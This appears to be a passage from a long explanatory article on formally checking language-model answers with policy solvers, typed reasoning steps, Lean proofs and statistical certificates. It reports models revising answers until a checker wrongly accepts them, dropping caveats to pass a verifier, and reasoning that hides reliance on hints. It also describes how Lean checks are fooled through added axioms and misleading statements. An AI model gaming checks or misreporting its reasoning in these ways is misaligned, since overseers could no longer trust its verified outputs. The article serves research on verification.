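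An and colleagues returned this feedback to a language model and let it revise its answers about the policies of six businesses. Over three rounds, the share of answers that ARc labeled Valid rose from 9% to 46%. Many revisions probably added a missing condition, which makes an answer more accurate and easier to prove.

That experiment used ARc both to give feedback and to judge the results, and a model that keeps revising until a checker approves may find a wording that the checker wrongly accepts. A test on ConditionalQA is more informative because it included the 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, ARc had approved an answer to one of them. A panel of three model judges, which had to agree unanimously, approved answers to nine, and a single Sonnet 3.7 judge approved answers to all 14.

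Within five rounds, 83% of the answers originally found Invalid and 69% of those found Satisfiable became Valid, compared with 25% of the ambiguous ones. None of the Impossible ones did, because changing the answer can't resolve a contradiction between two rules.

People therefore need to correct the rules. To help them, ARc lists contradictory rules and unused variables, displays the logic as structured English, and generates test cases from the rules. In Arroyo's trial, an expenses policy became 55 rules and 70 variables. One generated test case was an employee spending $1,001 on something other than travel without prior approval. This was possible under the written policy, though Arroyo thought the company probably did not intend it.

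In the Ryanair study, several hours of work correcting the rules raised the number of right answers ARc approved from 11 to 20 of 44, and reduced the number of wrong answers it approved from 2 to 0 of 18. The reviewers had to settle some ambiguities themselves, such as whether a five-hour delay entitles passengers to a refund if they flew anyway. They had also used some of the test questions while correcting the rules, and only about a third of the questions were new. Even if all had been new, approving none of 18 wrong answers would be consistent with a false acceptance rate of up to about 15%.

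This work gets harder as policies grow. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, far more than most reviewers could check carefully.

### What a valid finding leaves unchecked

AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding*, a page for programmers, describes the claims in a Valid finding as "definitively true". Other AWS documentation is more careful. It explains that a Valid finding covers only the parts of the text that the models translated into the policy's variables, and gives this example:

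"I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note."

If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the models may translate the sentence as "there is a doctor's note, so late submission is allowed". The rules allow that, so the finding is Valid.

AWS expects the service to list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise in such a case, and it advises developers to treat untranslated text as a warning. It also suggests adding variables for missing concepts, but here developers would also have to change the rule to require a genuine note. In this kind of logic, an extra premise can never cancel a conclusion, so a rule that accepts any doctor's note would still accept a fake one.

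AWS bases an answer's overall result on its worst finding, but the published ranking from worst to best leaves out NoTranslations. An answer with one proven claim and one untranslated claim might therefore be rated Valid overall. The service returns its findings but never blocks an answer, so the company's own software must determine how to handle them. A fail-closed system would show an answer as verified only if every finding was Valid and no premise or claim was left untranslated.

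The solver also assumes that the premises are true, including any that come from the chatbot's answer rather than the user's question. For example, an employee might mention that she works full-time but not how long she has been there, and the chatbot might reply, "Since you have worked here for 18 months, you can take parental leave." If the models translate the 18 months as a premise, the answer is Valid because an employee with 18 months of service would qualify, even though the chatbot made the number up. The finding lists `tenureMonths = 18` among its premises, so the company's software could compare that value with the employee's personnel record before showing her the answer.

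## Reasoning written as typed steps

A solver can't detect whether the chatbot invented the employee's 18 months of service. Some systems try to expose such inventions by having the model write its reasoning as steps, each naming its premises and the rule it applies. The claim about 18 months of service then needs its own step, and a checker can look for its source.

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling et al., 2023) presented an early version for language models, a format called Natural Program. It structures the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model numbers the premises it takes from the question, and each step cites the ones it uses. The model then checks each step separately using only the cited premises, so irrelevant text can't affect the check. A model still does all the checking in this format. Later systems give part of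 it to a program, and one of them takes its method from type theory.

### Propositions as types

The Curry–Howard correspondence between logic and programming matches each proposition with a type, and each proof of the proposition with a program of that type. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) lists the main cases. A proof of "*P* and *Q*" is a pair that contains a proof of each. A proof of "if *P*, then *Q*" is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*.

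The parental leave rule makes a small example. Let F be the proposition that the employee works full-time, T that she has more than 12 months of service, and E that she is eligible. The colon means "has the type":

1. `rule : F × T → E` (from the policy)
2. `f : F` (from her personnel record)
3. `t : T` (from her personnel record)
4. `(f, t) : F × T` (pairing lines 2 and 3)
5. `rule(f, t) : E` (applying line 1 to line 4)

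If her record doesn't include her length of service, there is no line 3, and the model can write at most `rule(f)`. The rule takes a pair of type F × T, but here it receives only something of type F, so the missing premise causes a type error and a type checker rejects the step.

The model can still prove a weaker claim. A function that takes `t` and returns `rule(f, t)` has the type T → E, which means "if she has more than 12 months of service, she is eligible". The type checker therefore accepts the conditional answer and rejects the unconditional one.

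But the model could also restore line 3 by declaring `t : T` as an assumption. The derivation would then pass, because a type checker checks only that the conclusion follows from the declared premises.

### Types for word problems

Perrier applied the correspondence to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GPT-5 wrote each solution as a small program with premises, operations and an answer, and gave every value a unit such as "count" or "usd". For a bush with 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones, the program multiplies 6 by 20, adds 67 and returns 187, all in counts. Software turns the program into a graph and checks that each operation has the inputs it needs, that the units are compatible, and that a path leads from the premises to the answer.

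These types are much weaker than the propositions in the leave example. Addition takes two numbers and returns a number, so a well-typed program shows only that the answer is a number of raspberries, which could be 3 or 187.

One of Perrier's examples shows the limits of checking units. Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the program correctly gave a total of $940. But it had labelled the 60 as a count, so the subtraction mixed units and the stricter of two acceptance rules rejected the right answer. If the program had labelled everything in dollars but added the 60 instead of subtracting, the total would have been wrong but passed the unit check. The unit rules also forbid division by dollars, so they don't allow a program to calculate how many $3 tickets $12 will buy.

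Perrier sampled three programs for each of 199 questions, discarded those that failed the rule, and took the most common answer among the rest. If none passed, the system abstained. The relaxed rule requires a path to the answer and valid inputs for at least 30% of the steps. The strict rule raises the threshold to 80% and adds requirements for units and numerical consistency.

| | Relaxed rule | Strict rule |
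|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, of 199 | 140 | 112 |
| Right when answered | 139 | 108 |
| Programs accepted, of 1,200 | 586 | 514 |
| Accepted programs with the right answer | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Rejected programs with the right answer | 40.9% | 42.4% |
| False acceptance rate | 17% | 10% |

The two halves of the table can't come from the same experiment. Three samples for each of 199 questions make 597 programs, not 1,200, and the 140 questions answered under the relaxed rule could have had at most 420 accepted programs.

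The headline result is even weaker. Perrier reports that GPT-5 got 19.6% of the questions right when asked only for an answer and 69.8% with the relaxed rule. In Le's tests, a model with 7 billion parameters got more than 80% of GSM8K right, though its output format included a field for reasoning. GPT-5's low score suggests a fault in the setup, and Perrier says that outputs were often cut off. This could also explain part of the gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected programs, since an incomplete program is likely to fail the check and give the wrong answer.

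### Two planted errors in VeryTrace

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) lets the model reason in ordinary language, then has a second model translate that reasoning into typed steps. Before the translation, a separate call reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints, so the model's reasoning can't influence the list. Each type of step then gets its own check.

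| Type | What the step contains | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | An expression and its result | A program evaluates the expression |
| Assume | A premise from the problem's context | A model judges whether it fits the context |
| Deduce | Premises, a rule and a claim | A model judges whether the claim follows by that rule |
| Conclude | The final answer | A model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims |

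A program also checks that every premise refers to a listed fact or an earlier step, and tests any constraint that can be written as a formula, such as a rule that a robot must not enter a certain square. The deduction rules include "if A then B; A; therefore B" and a fallback, called direct deduction, for inferences that fit no other rule.

In an invented problem, a clinic has 3 boxes of 50 syringes (fact 1) and uses 14 syringes every day (fact 2). How many are left after a week? The table shows a correct solution and two with planted errors.

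| Step | Type | Content | Premises | Correct | Wrong calculation | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute | `stock = 3 * 50` | Fact 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | Assume | `days` the clinic is open per week | Context | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Compute | `used = 14 * days` | Fact 2, step 2 | 98 | **96** | 70 |
| 4 | Compute | `left = stock - used` | Steps 1 and 3 | 52 | 54 | 80 |
| 5 | Conclude | `left` syringes remain | Step 4 | 52 | 54 | 80 |

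The program evaluates 14 × 7, gets 98, and reports that step 3 gives 96 instead. The model can then correct that step and the ones that depend on it.

The false assumption of a five-day week passes every mechanical check, because 5 is a valid number of days and the arithmetic that follows is correct. Only the model that audits step 2 can catch the error, by comparing the step with the words "every day" in fact 2. Even that model may miss it, because the translation prompt includes an instruction to add any assumption found in the reasoning to the problem's context. The five-day week may therefore already be on the list that the auditor checks step 2 against. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether this lets false assumptions through.

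A wrong formula could also pass. If step 3 were `used = 14 + days`, the program would confirm that the result is 21. Auditing the conclusion would help little, since that audit assumes all earlier claims are valid.

### What VeryTrace's results measure

When a check fails, VeryTrace returns the error to the model, which can revise its solution up to five times. The table shows accuracy with and without this process on competition maths, plans for a robot in a grid, and questions about family relationships.

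| Model | Maths | Robot plans | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3% → 26.7% | 8.7% → 36.3% | 36.7% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 53.3% → 80.0% | 40.0% → 78.0% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 83.3% → 90.0% | 60.3% → 89.3% | 36.0% → 70.0% |

The last row is the fairest test because Qwen3-Next Thinking translated and audited its own reasoning, while the other two models had help from this stronger one. It solved two more of the 30 maths problems, and its gain in planning was large. Natural Program raised its planning score only to 68.3%.

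Most of that gain remained when Zhong and colleagues replaced the mechanical checks with model audits. Planning accuracy fell from 90.3% to 86.7%, still far above the 60.3% without verification. The benefit seems to come mainly from specific feedback and the chance to try again.

These scores also don't show how reliable a verified answer is. Zhong and colleagues give no acceptance rate or coverage for the three benchmarks, and the system returns its answer after the last revision even if that answer failed verification. To make the system fail-closed, a hospital would need to change it to withhold those answers.

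A separate test measured the checker alone on solutions to grade-school maths problems, roughly half of which contained an error. It accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. Of the solutions it accepted, 89.5% were sound.

### Premises written by the checker

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver instead of the model's judgment to check each deduction. A language model translates each step into logic, and the solver, Z3, tests whether it follows from what came before. In one example, one step is that Charlie was born in 2005, and a later step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The later step doesn't follow without a rule about ages, so a model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The step then passes.

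Writing reasoning as typed steps makes hidden premises visible and sometimes exposes a mistake. In one chain of reasoning about drug delivery, a model stated that certain channels in cell membranes admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and concluded that large therapeutic molecules can pass through. VeriCoT added the premise that these therapeutic molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found the contradiction.

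But the checker is then filling in a missing premise that should have counted as an error. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it could supply "the sky is purple" if a step needed it, so they have another model judge the premises. On questions about tax law, that model judged 83.9% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

VeriCoT was tested on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. In the last two columns, which are calculated from the paper's results, a chain counts as one that should be rejected if its final answer was wrong.

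| Test | Chains accepted | Right among accepted | Right overall | Recall | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 56% | 11% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 26% | 21% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 17% | 10% |

VeriCoT separates right answers from wrong ones well on the puzzles, whose rules are already close to logic. On the biomedical questions, it accepted 26% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was right. That test had 340 questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

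### When the translation differs from the text

A program can check only the typed version of the reasoning, but the reader usually sees the ordinary prose. If the model writes that the clinic uses 96 syringes and the translator corrects this to 98 in the typed steps, the steps pass the check while the text shown to the reader still contains the error.

Zhong and colleagues had a model rate how faithfully 400 translations matched the original reasoning, on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was about 7.7 when VeryTrace's verdict was correct and 7.6 when it was wrong, too small a difference for the rating to be useful in detecting wrong verdicts. Scores of 7 and 8 mean minor omissions or additions, and a minor addition such as a corrected number can hide an error.

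Perrier compared the typed programs with GPT-5's reasoning in ordinary language. In 43% of accepted cases, every operation in the program matched a line of the reasoning. In 19%, fewer than half of the operations did.

A developer could avoid the translator by forcing the model to reason in typed steps from the start, but this can reduce accuracy. When Perrier enforced a rigid grammar during generation, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 48.9%, much as it did in the studies of constrained decoding.

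### Better form without better correction

Feedback from a formal checker can lead a model to write more reasoning that the checker accepts without making its answers much more accurate. Feng and colleagues gave the model the errors that VeriCoT found and let it revise its reasoning. The share of accepted chains rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on the puzzles, from 25.3% to 33.4% on the biomedical questions and from 15.2% to 25.2% on tax law. The share of right answers fell by 1.7 points on the puzzles and rose by 0.6 points on the biomedical questions and 1.4 points on tax law.

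In one example, a chain of reasoning about a farm worker's employment included a caveat that there might be "jurisdictional implications" that the text of the statute didn't settle. VeriCoT couldn't translate the word "might", so the chain failed. The model deleted the caveat and the chain passed. Feng and colleagues regard the deleted step as unnecessary, and in this case it may have been, but a doctor would not want an assistant to drop "the rash might have been viral" because a verifier couldn't translate "might".

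Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested whether a fixed format helps a model correct itself without a solver. Qwen3-8B answered 100 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. After a wrong answer, it diagnosed the mistake and tried again, up to five times. In one condition, it wrote the diagnosis freely. In the other, constrained decoding made it choose one of five error types, such as "hallucination" or "formatting mismatch", and write a rule for the next attempt.

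When diagnoses had to follow a required format, all of them did, but accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% for free text. The model chose "formatting mismatch" in 96 of 100 first diagnoses, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Zhou calls this pattern "structure snowballing", in which the model keeps fixing the form of its answer and never gets to the error in its content.

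One question was whether the band Lawson or American Music Club has more members. The model's first two diagnoses attributed its failures to the format. The third was about content but supported American Music Club, which the benchmark counts as wrong. The next attempt succeeded only because the model answered "Lawson" instead of following its own correction.

The evidence for a general effect is thin. The drop in accuracy narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.059). Zhou chose the questions based on how the free-text version had done on them, so some answers would probably have changed on any second run. Many of the diagnoses may also have been right, because the scoring required exact wording. For example, it counted "Three" as wrong where the expected answer was "three centuries". The fixed format helped in that case, since the constrained model added the missing word while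 the free-text model repeated "Three".

Zhou attributes the failure to the mental effort of satisfying strict rules, but Lee points out that Zhou hypothesized this and did not measure it. A simpler contributing cause is that the list of error types had no value for abstaining.

### Whether the steps produced the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes that a model's reasoning steps can be logically correct yet have nothing to do with how it reached its conclusion, as when a person justifies a decision made for other reasons. To explain an answer, the steps must influence it and include all the factors that mattered.

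No check of the finished text can establish whether a model used its written steps to reach its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes a model whose next result depends on the previous step from one whose next result depends only on the original problem. In the syringe problem, both might write that the clinic uses 98 syringes and has 52 left. A researcher can tell them apart by changing the 98 to 90 and letting each model continue. A model that uses its written steps will answer 60, while one that worked out the answer from the original problem will still answer 52.

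*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers made this kind of edit to the reasoning of Claude models, cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. How much the written reasoning determined the answer varied substantially from task to task. In other experiments, researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt and check whether the model reports using it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

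A model that took its answer from a hint could still write valid typed steps that lead to that answer, and type checking has no obvious way to detect this. Perrier calls a well-typed chain a "verifiable certificate" of faithfulness in the abstract, but later concedes that the chains in the experiments may not have driven the model's answers.

Reasoning can also be turned into a graph of claims and the links between them. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) extract individual claims from models' reasoning about logic puzzles, such as which number belongs in a given square. The puzzle software can verify each claim, but a language model has to work out which claims depend on which. These links describe the logic of the text, and we would still need an experiment like the one with the syringes to find out whether the model used them.

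A model can guess an answer and then write valid steps that derive it from recorded premises, just as it can find a citation after answering. Those steps still support the answer, so an employer can rely on a chatbot's valid derivation that one employee qualifies for leave. The derivation is much weaker evidence that the chatbot will apply the same rule to the next employee, because the chatbot may have based its first answer on something that never appeared in the steps.

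## Mathematical and statistical claims checked in Lean

How a model reached its answer matters less in mathematics, because a valid proof establishes a theorem no matter who found it. Lean, a proof assistant (a program that can check such proofs), has become a common choice for proofs that language models write.

Lean relies on the correspondence between propositions and types from the parental leave example, so a proof is an expression whose type is the theorem's statement:

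`theorem small_sum : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof follows the `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, which works only if both sides compute to the same value. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, computes both sides and accepts the proof. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel would reject the proof.

Longer proofs usually rely on tactics, which are commands that search for the next steps. The kernel checks the entire expression the tactics produce, so a faulty tactic or a language model's wrong guess can waste time but can't get an invalid step accepted. The packet filter's proof also relied on a small checker to verify the work of an untrusted producer.

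*Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (Florath, 2026) uses Lean on problems like the football pool. If three matches can each end in a win, a draw or a loss, five tickets are the fewest that guarantee at least one ticket with no more than one wrong prediction. Proving this in Lean requires a list of five tickets that covers all 27 possible outcomes and a proof that no four tickets do. Counting alone can't rule out four tickets, because each ticket covers seven outcomes and four would cover 28 if none of them overlapped.

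Lean can check a list of tickets from any source. For six, seven and eight matches, Florath copied lists of 73, 186 and 486 tickets from a 1989 paper and had Lean check that they work. Checking long lists in the kernel takes a lot of computing power, so Florath also offers a faster mode that uses Lean's compiled evaluator. Anyone who uses that mode has to trust the evaluator as well as the kernel.

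### Unfinished proofs and added axioms

Lean lets users postpone a step by writing the placeholder `sorry`:

`theorem bad_sum : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry`

Lean prints a warning, but the kernel accepts the theorem. The reason, as Koomullil (2026) explains in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, is that Lean implements `sorry` as an axiom that can stand in for a proof of anything. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and users can add their own:

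`axiom anything : ∀ P : Prop, P`

This declares every proposition true, so `anything _` proves that 2 + 2 = 5 without a `sorry` or a warning.

Searching a Lean proof for `sorry` is not a complete check, because someone can also fill a gap by adding an axiom. In August 2026, OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results in mathematics and computer science. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the repository had a "sorry" count of zero and takes this to mean that no step was left unproven. That conclusion holds only if no axiom was added to fill a gap.

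The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, settles the question. It lists every axiom the proof depends on, including those used by other theorems that the proof cites, so a `sorry` buried several lemmas deep still appears. Koomullil's system accepts a proof only if the list contains nothing beyond three standard axioms:

- `propext` treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other.
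- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known to have one.

The audit finds missing steps, but it can't detect a statement that differs from what the author meant. Someone could name the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 `riemann_hypothesis`, and it would pass both the kernel and the audit, because neither checks whether a theorem's name matches its statement. Definitions can cause the same problem less obviously. If a file defines a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself, then 1 counts as prime, and every theorem about primes in that file is about a set that includes 1.

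### Three provable statements that mislead

The first example concerns natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on:

`theorem below_zero (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 := absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)`

In words, if a natural number is less than zero, it equals itself plus one. The proof works because no natural number is less than zero, so the condition leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same proof would work for any other conclusion. This is why ARc, the policy checker, had to rule out contradictory premises before it could call an answer valid. The contradiction is obvious here, but in a theorem with ten conditions it may take a specialist to notice that no object satisfies them all.

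The second example concerns subtraction. A natural number can't be negative, so Lean rounds negative results up to zero:

`example : 3 - 5 = 0 := rfl`

Take the clinic with 150 syringes that uses 14 a day. A model that wants to show that the clinic never runs short might write:

`theorem never_short (days : Nat) : 0 ≤ 150 - 14 * days := Nat.zero_le _`

Lean accepts this for any number of days. Over 11 days the clinic needs 154 syringes, four more than it has, but Lean computes 150 − 154 as 0. If the model had used integers, the difference would be −4, and the theorem would be false.

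Division by zero also returns zero, here for the rational numbers ℚ:

`example : (0 : ℚ) / 0 = 0 := div_zero 0`

Suppose a developer wants to prove that at most 5% of the claims a checker accepts are wrong. For a checker that accepts nothing, that share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined in ordinary arithmetic. In Lean, dividing zero by zero gives 0, so the developer can prove the guarantee for a checker that never accepts a claim.

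These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent. A function in Lean has to return some value for every input of its type, and returning zero when the divisor is zero is simpler than requiring a proof for every division that the divisor is nonzero. Theorems include that condition where they need it. For example, Lean's library proves that *a*/*b* × *b* = *a* only for nonzero *b*.

Florath handles such a case carefully. A rook on a board of *q* by *q* squares covers 1 + 2(*q* − 1) squares, counting its own, which makes five on a three-by-three board. When *q* is 0, Lean evaluates *q* − 1 as 0, so the formula gives one covered square on a board that has none. Florath's theorem is still correct, because it states that the formula holds for every square where the rook could stand, and an empty board has no squares. The theorem is vacuous for the empty board, as in the first example, but here Florath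 intended it.

### How to test a formal statement

The most reliable test is for someone who knows the subject to read the statement and every definition it uses. On the AI formalization leaderboard on Lean's website, software verifies submitted proofs, but new problems are carefully reviewed before they join the benchmark. The organisers want problems that mostly use existing definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, with perhaps a page of additional setup, which also limits how much a reviewer has to read.

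Some mistakes are easier to find by machine. A program can try to derive a contradiction from a theorem's conditions, which would expose `below_zero` at once. It can also test particular values, but at 11 days `never_short` reduces to 0 ≥ 0, which is true. To find the mistake, the program would have to compare Lean's result for the remaining stock with the −4 a person would calculate.

A third test compares the statement with a trusted version of the same theorem, as Singh and colleagues did for logic problems. They checked for logical equivalence, which is less informative for theorems because any two provable theorems imply each other. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4 in this sense. The test therefore has to require that each version follow from the other by short, routine steps, and some faithful translations will fail it.

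Singh and colleagues trained their detector on logic problems, so it might do much worse on research mathematics, and its score doesn't show how often models misstate theorems. A new theorem also has no trusted version to compare against. A developer could use redundant translation instead, but it would have the same weakness as in ARc.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

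Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If each of the 372 families has one main result, that is about 156 results. A family can also contain consequences and alternative proofs, so a manuscript may have no Lean proof of its own even if its family's main result does.

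OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Formalizing the argument would probably have exposed the mistake, because Lean's kernel would reject a proof with a wrong sign in one of its steps.

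OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and a fix to an outdated citation among the changes. Lean could have caught the faulty proofs. It could also have helped clarify hypotheses, because a formal theorem must state every condition explicitly, but it could not have determined whether a condition was the one the author meant.

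Mathematicians have read only a small part of the collection so far. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority that Lean hasn't checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, which would have been a fail-closed approach.

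Readers can't check whether a Lean theorem matches a manuscript if they can't understand what the manuscript claims. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, and Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* also notes that mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and significance of a formally verified result.

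Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suggested the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If they are right, and the model also wrote the Lean statements, no person had decided in advance what the theorem should be for some results. A reviewer could still compare the Lean statement with the manuscript, but a mistake the model made in posing the question would appear in both.

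The same concern applied to the ten results from August. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that having Lean proofs doesn't mean all ten results prove what they are supposed to, although he thought they looked good so far. OpenAI states in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped formalize the proofs and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. Specialists can read every statement when there are only ten results, but doing so for 372 families takes far longer.

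Formalizing the remaining results may be easier than having people read their statements. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the argument and another 17 to formalize and verify it. If other results are similar, machines could formalize most of the collection well before people have read the statements.

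### Study designs as types

Researchers often apply statistical theorems where their conditions don't hold. For example, a medical trial might use a test that gives false alarms at most 5% of the time, but only if the researchers fix the number of patients in advance. If they instead test after every few patients and stop at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the 5% guarantee no longer applies.

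*StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) describes a language for writing a study's design as a program that software can check for such mismatches. The model of the data, the sampling plan, the hypothesis and the analysis each have their own type. The software rejects a test for counts if it is applied to a model of continuous measurements. Other rules check, for example, that the hypothesis and the analysis belong to the same model. StatClaim doesn't require a language model, but a language model that drafts a study plan could write the program.

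In Manathunga's first example, two groups of 50 patients receive different treatments, and Fisher's exact test compares the shares that respond. The null hypothesis is that both groups have the same probability of responding. The claim to prove is that the test's Type I error, its probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, is at most 5%:

for every θ in *H*, *P*θ(*R*) ≤ α

Here *H* is the set of cases in which the null hypothesis is true, *R* is the event that the test rejects it, and α is 1/20. StatClaim turns the program into this statement, applies a general theorem about Fisher's test from its library, and has Lean check the result. The proof covers every shared probability of response from 0 to 1.

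If the researcher changes the sampling plan from `fixed` to `adaptive`, so the data may determine when the study stops, StatClaim reports that the claim lacks a justification. It adds that the missing justification is not evidence of a higher error rate. This is a good use of an abstention value, since the claim might still be true.

Every result carries one of four grades:

| Grade | What the claim rests on |
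|---|---|
| Proved | A proof that Lean has checked |
| Conditional | A Lean proof that combines several guarantees, which it assumes |
| Cited | A published result whose requirements fit the design |
| Declared | The author's word |

A trial with two planned looks at the data shows how the conditional grade works. If each look has a false alarm probability of at most 2.5%, the probability of a false alarm at either look is at most 5%. Lean checks the addition, but the two 2.5% bounds remain assumptions. A program's summary reports the weakest grade among its results, so one proved claim can't make the whole plan look proved.

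### What a StatClaim certificate covers

StatClaim issues a certificate only if Lean accepts the proof and an audit finds no axioms beyond the three standard ones. Anyone with the right software versions can replay the certificate. Replaying it regenerates the expected theorem from the recorded inputs and checks the proof again, so the check fails if someone edits the certificate to lower the guaranteed error rate.

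| A certificate can establish | It does not establish |
|---|---|
| The test's error rate stays within the bound under the declared model | The declared model describes the patients in the study |
| The test has the required power (chance of detecting an effect) at the planned response rate | The real response rate will be the planned one |
| The p-value is correct for the counts supplied | The counts are genuine, or the null hypothesis is true or false |
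| For some designs, no smaller study in the searched range would do | The researchers chose the outcome measure before they saw the data |

Certificates don't cover simulations, approximate power formulas or calculations of how precise an estimate will be. The trusted base includes the Lean kernel, the library's statistical definitions and the Python code that translates a design into a theorem. An error in that translation could produce a valid proof about the wrong design.

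Manathunga tested StatClaim on 102 trial designs that the statistician Richard Simon published in 1989. Under the first design, a trial enrols nine patients and stops if none responds. Otherwise it enrols 15 more, and the treatment counts as promising if more than two of the 24 respond. A useless treatment with a true response rate of 5% has a 9.3% chance of being wrongly found promising, while a treatment with a true rate of 25% has a 90.3% chance of being found promising. Lean proved that all 102 designs meet their stated error and power targets. Simon also chose each design to minimize either the average or the maximum number of patients, and StatClaim confirmed those choices by numerical search, without a proof.

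Four of the early-stopping probabilities printed in the old tables differ from StatClaim's by more than 0.005. Separate R software agrees with StatClaim, so the printed values are probably wrong. The test provides little evidence about whether researchers will describe their own studies correctly, because Simon's designs are already precise.

In a second test, Manathunga encoded part of the analysis plan for a trial in chronic lung disease, and most of the evidence came out as cited or conditional. For one outcome, a symptom score, the plan set a margin of −0.1, which makes sense if higher scores are better. If higher scores mean worse symptoms, the null hypothesis should use +0.1. Neither the plan nor the protocol states the direction. Lean would accept either sign, but StatClaim lists the direction as an assumption, so a reviewer can question it.

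### Patent analysis with unverified scores

The uncertain inputs in Koomullil's patent system are judgments by a machine-learning model, whereas those in StatClaim are descriptions that a researcher can check against the study. A patent claim lists the features of an invention, and the system estimates how closely a product matches them. The model breaks the claim into features, finds relevant passages in the product's documentation, and gives each match a score from 0 to 1. Lean then handles the calculation that combines the scores, taking into account which features depend on others.

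Suppose a patent claim has four equally important features, none of which depends on another, and the model scores a product 1, 1, 1 and 0. The coverage is the average, 75%. If the model misreads a data sheet and gives the fourth feature 0.9, the coverage rises to 97.5%, and Lean can certify that figure too. The error could decide a case, because a product generally infringes a claim only if it has every feature, and the wrong score makes this product appear to have all four.

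Koomullil is unusually explicit about which results have proofs:

| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| The dependencies between features contain no loops | Proved in Lean |
| Coverage lies between 0 and 100 | Proved in Lean |
| The certified coverage equals the formula for the weighted average | Proved in Lean |
| The program that writes coverage certificates works as specified | Proved in Lean |
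| The method for deciding whether a company is free to sell a product is correct | Informal sketch |
| The methods for comparing readings of a claim, checking related claims and finding near-equivalents are correct | Informal sketch |
| The match scores are accurate | Not checked |

The proved results are modest. One is that a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1, expressed as a percentage, lies between 0 and 100, which is obvious. Another is that coverage equals its formula, and the proof only unfolds the definition. These proofs would catch an arithmetic bug, but a patent lawyer is more likely to worry about whether the product has the fourth feature. The abstract also calls the functions that combine the scores "proven-correct", although the paper lists its main theorem about their behavior as an informal sketch.

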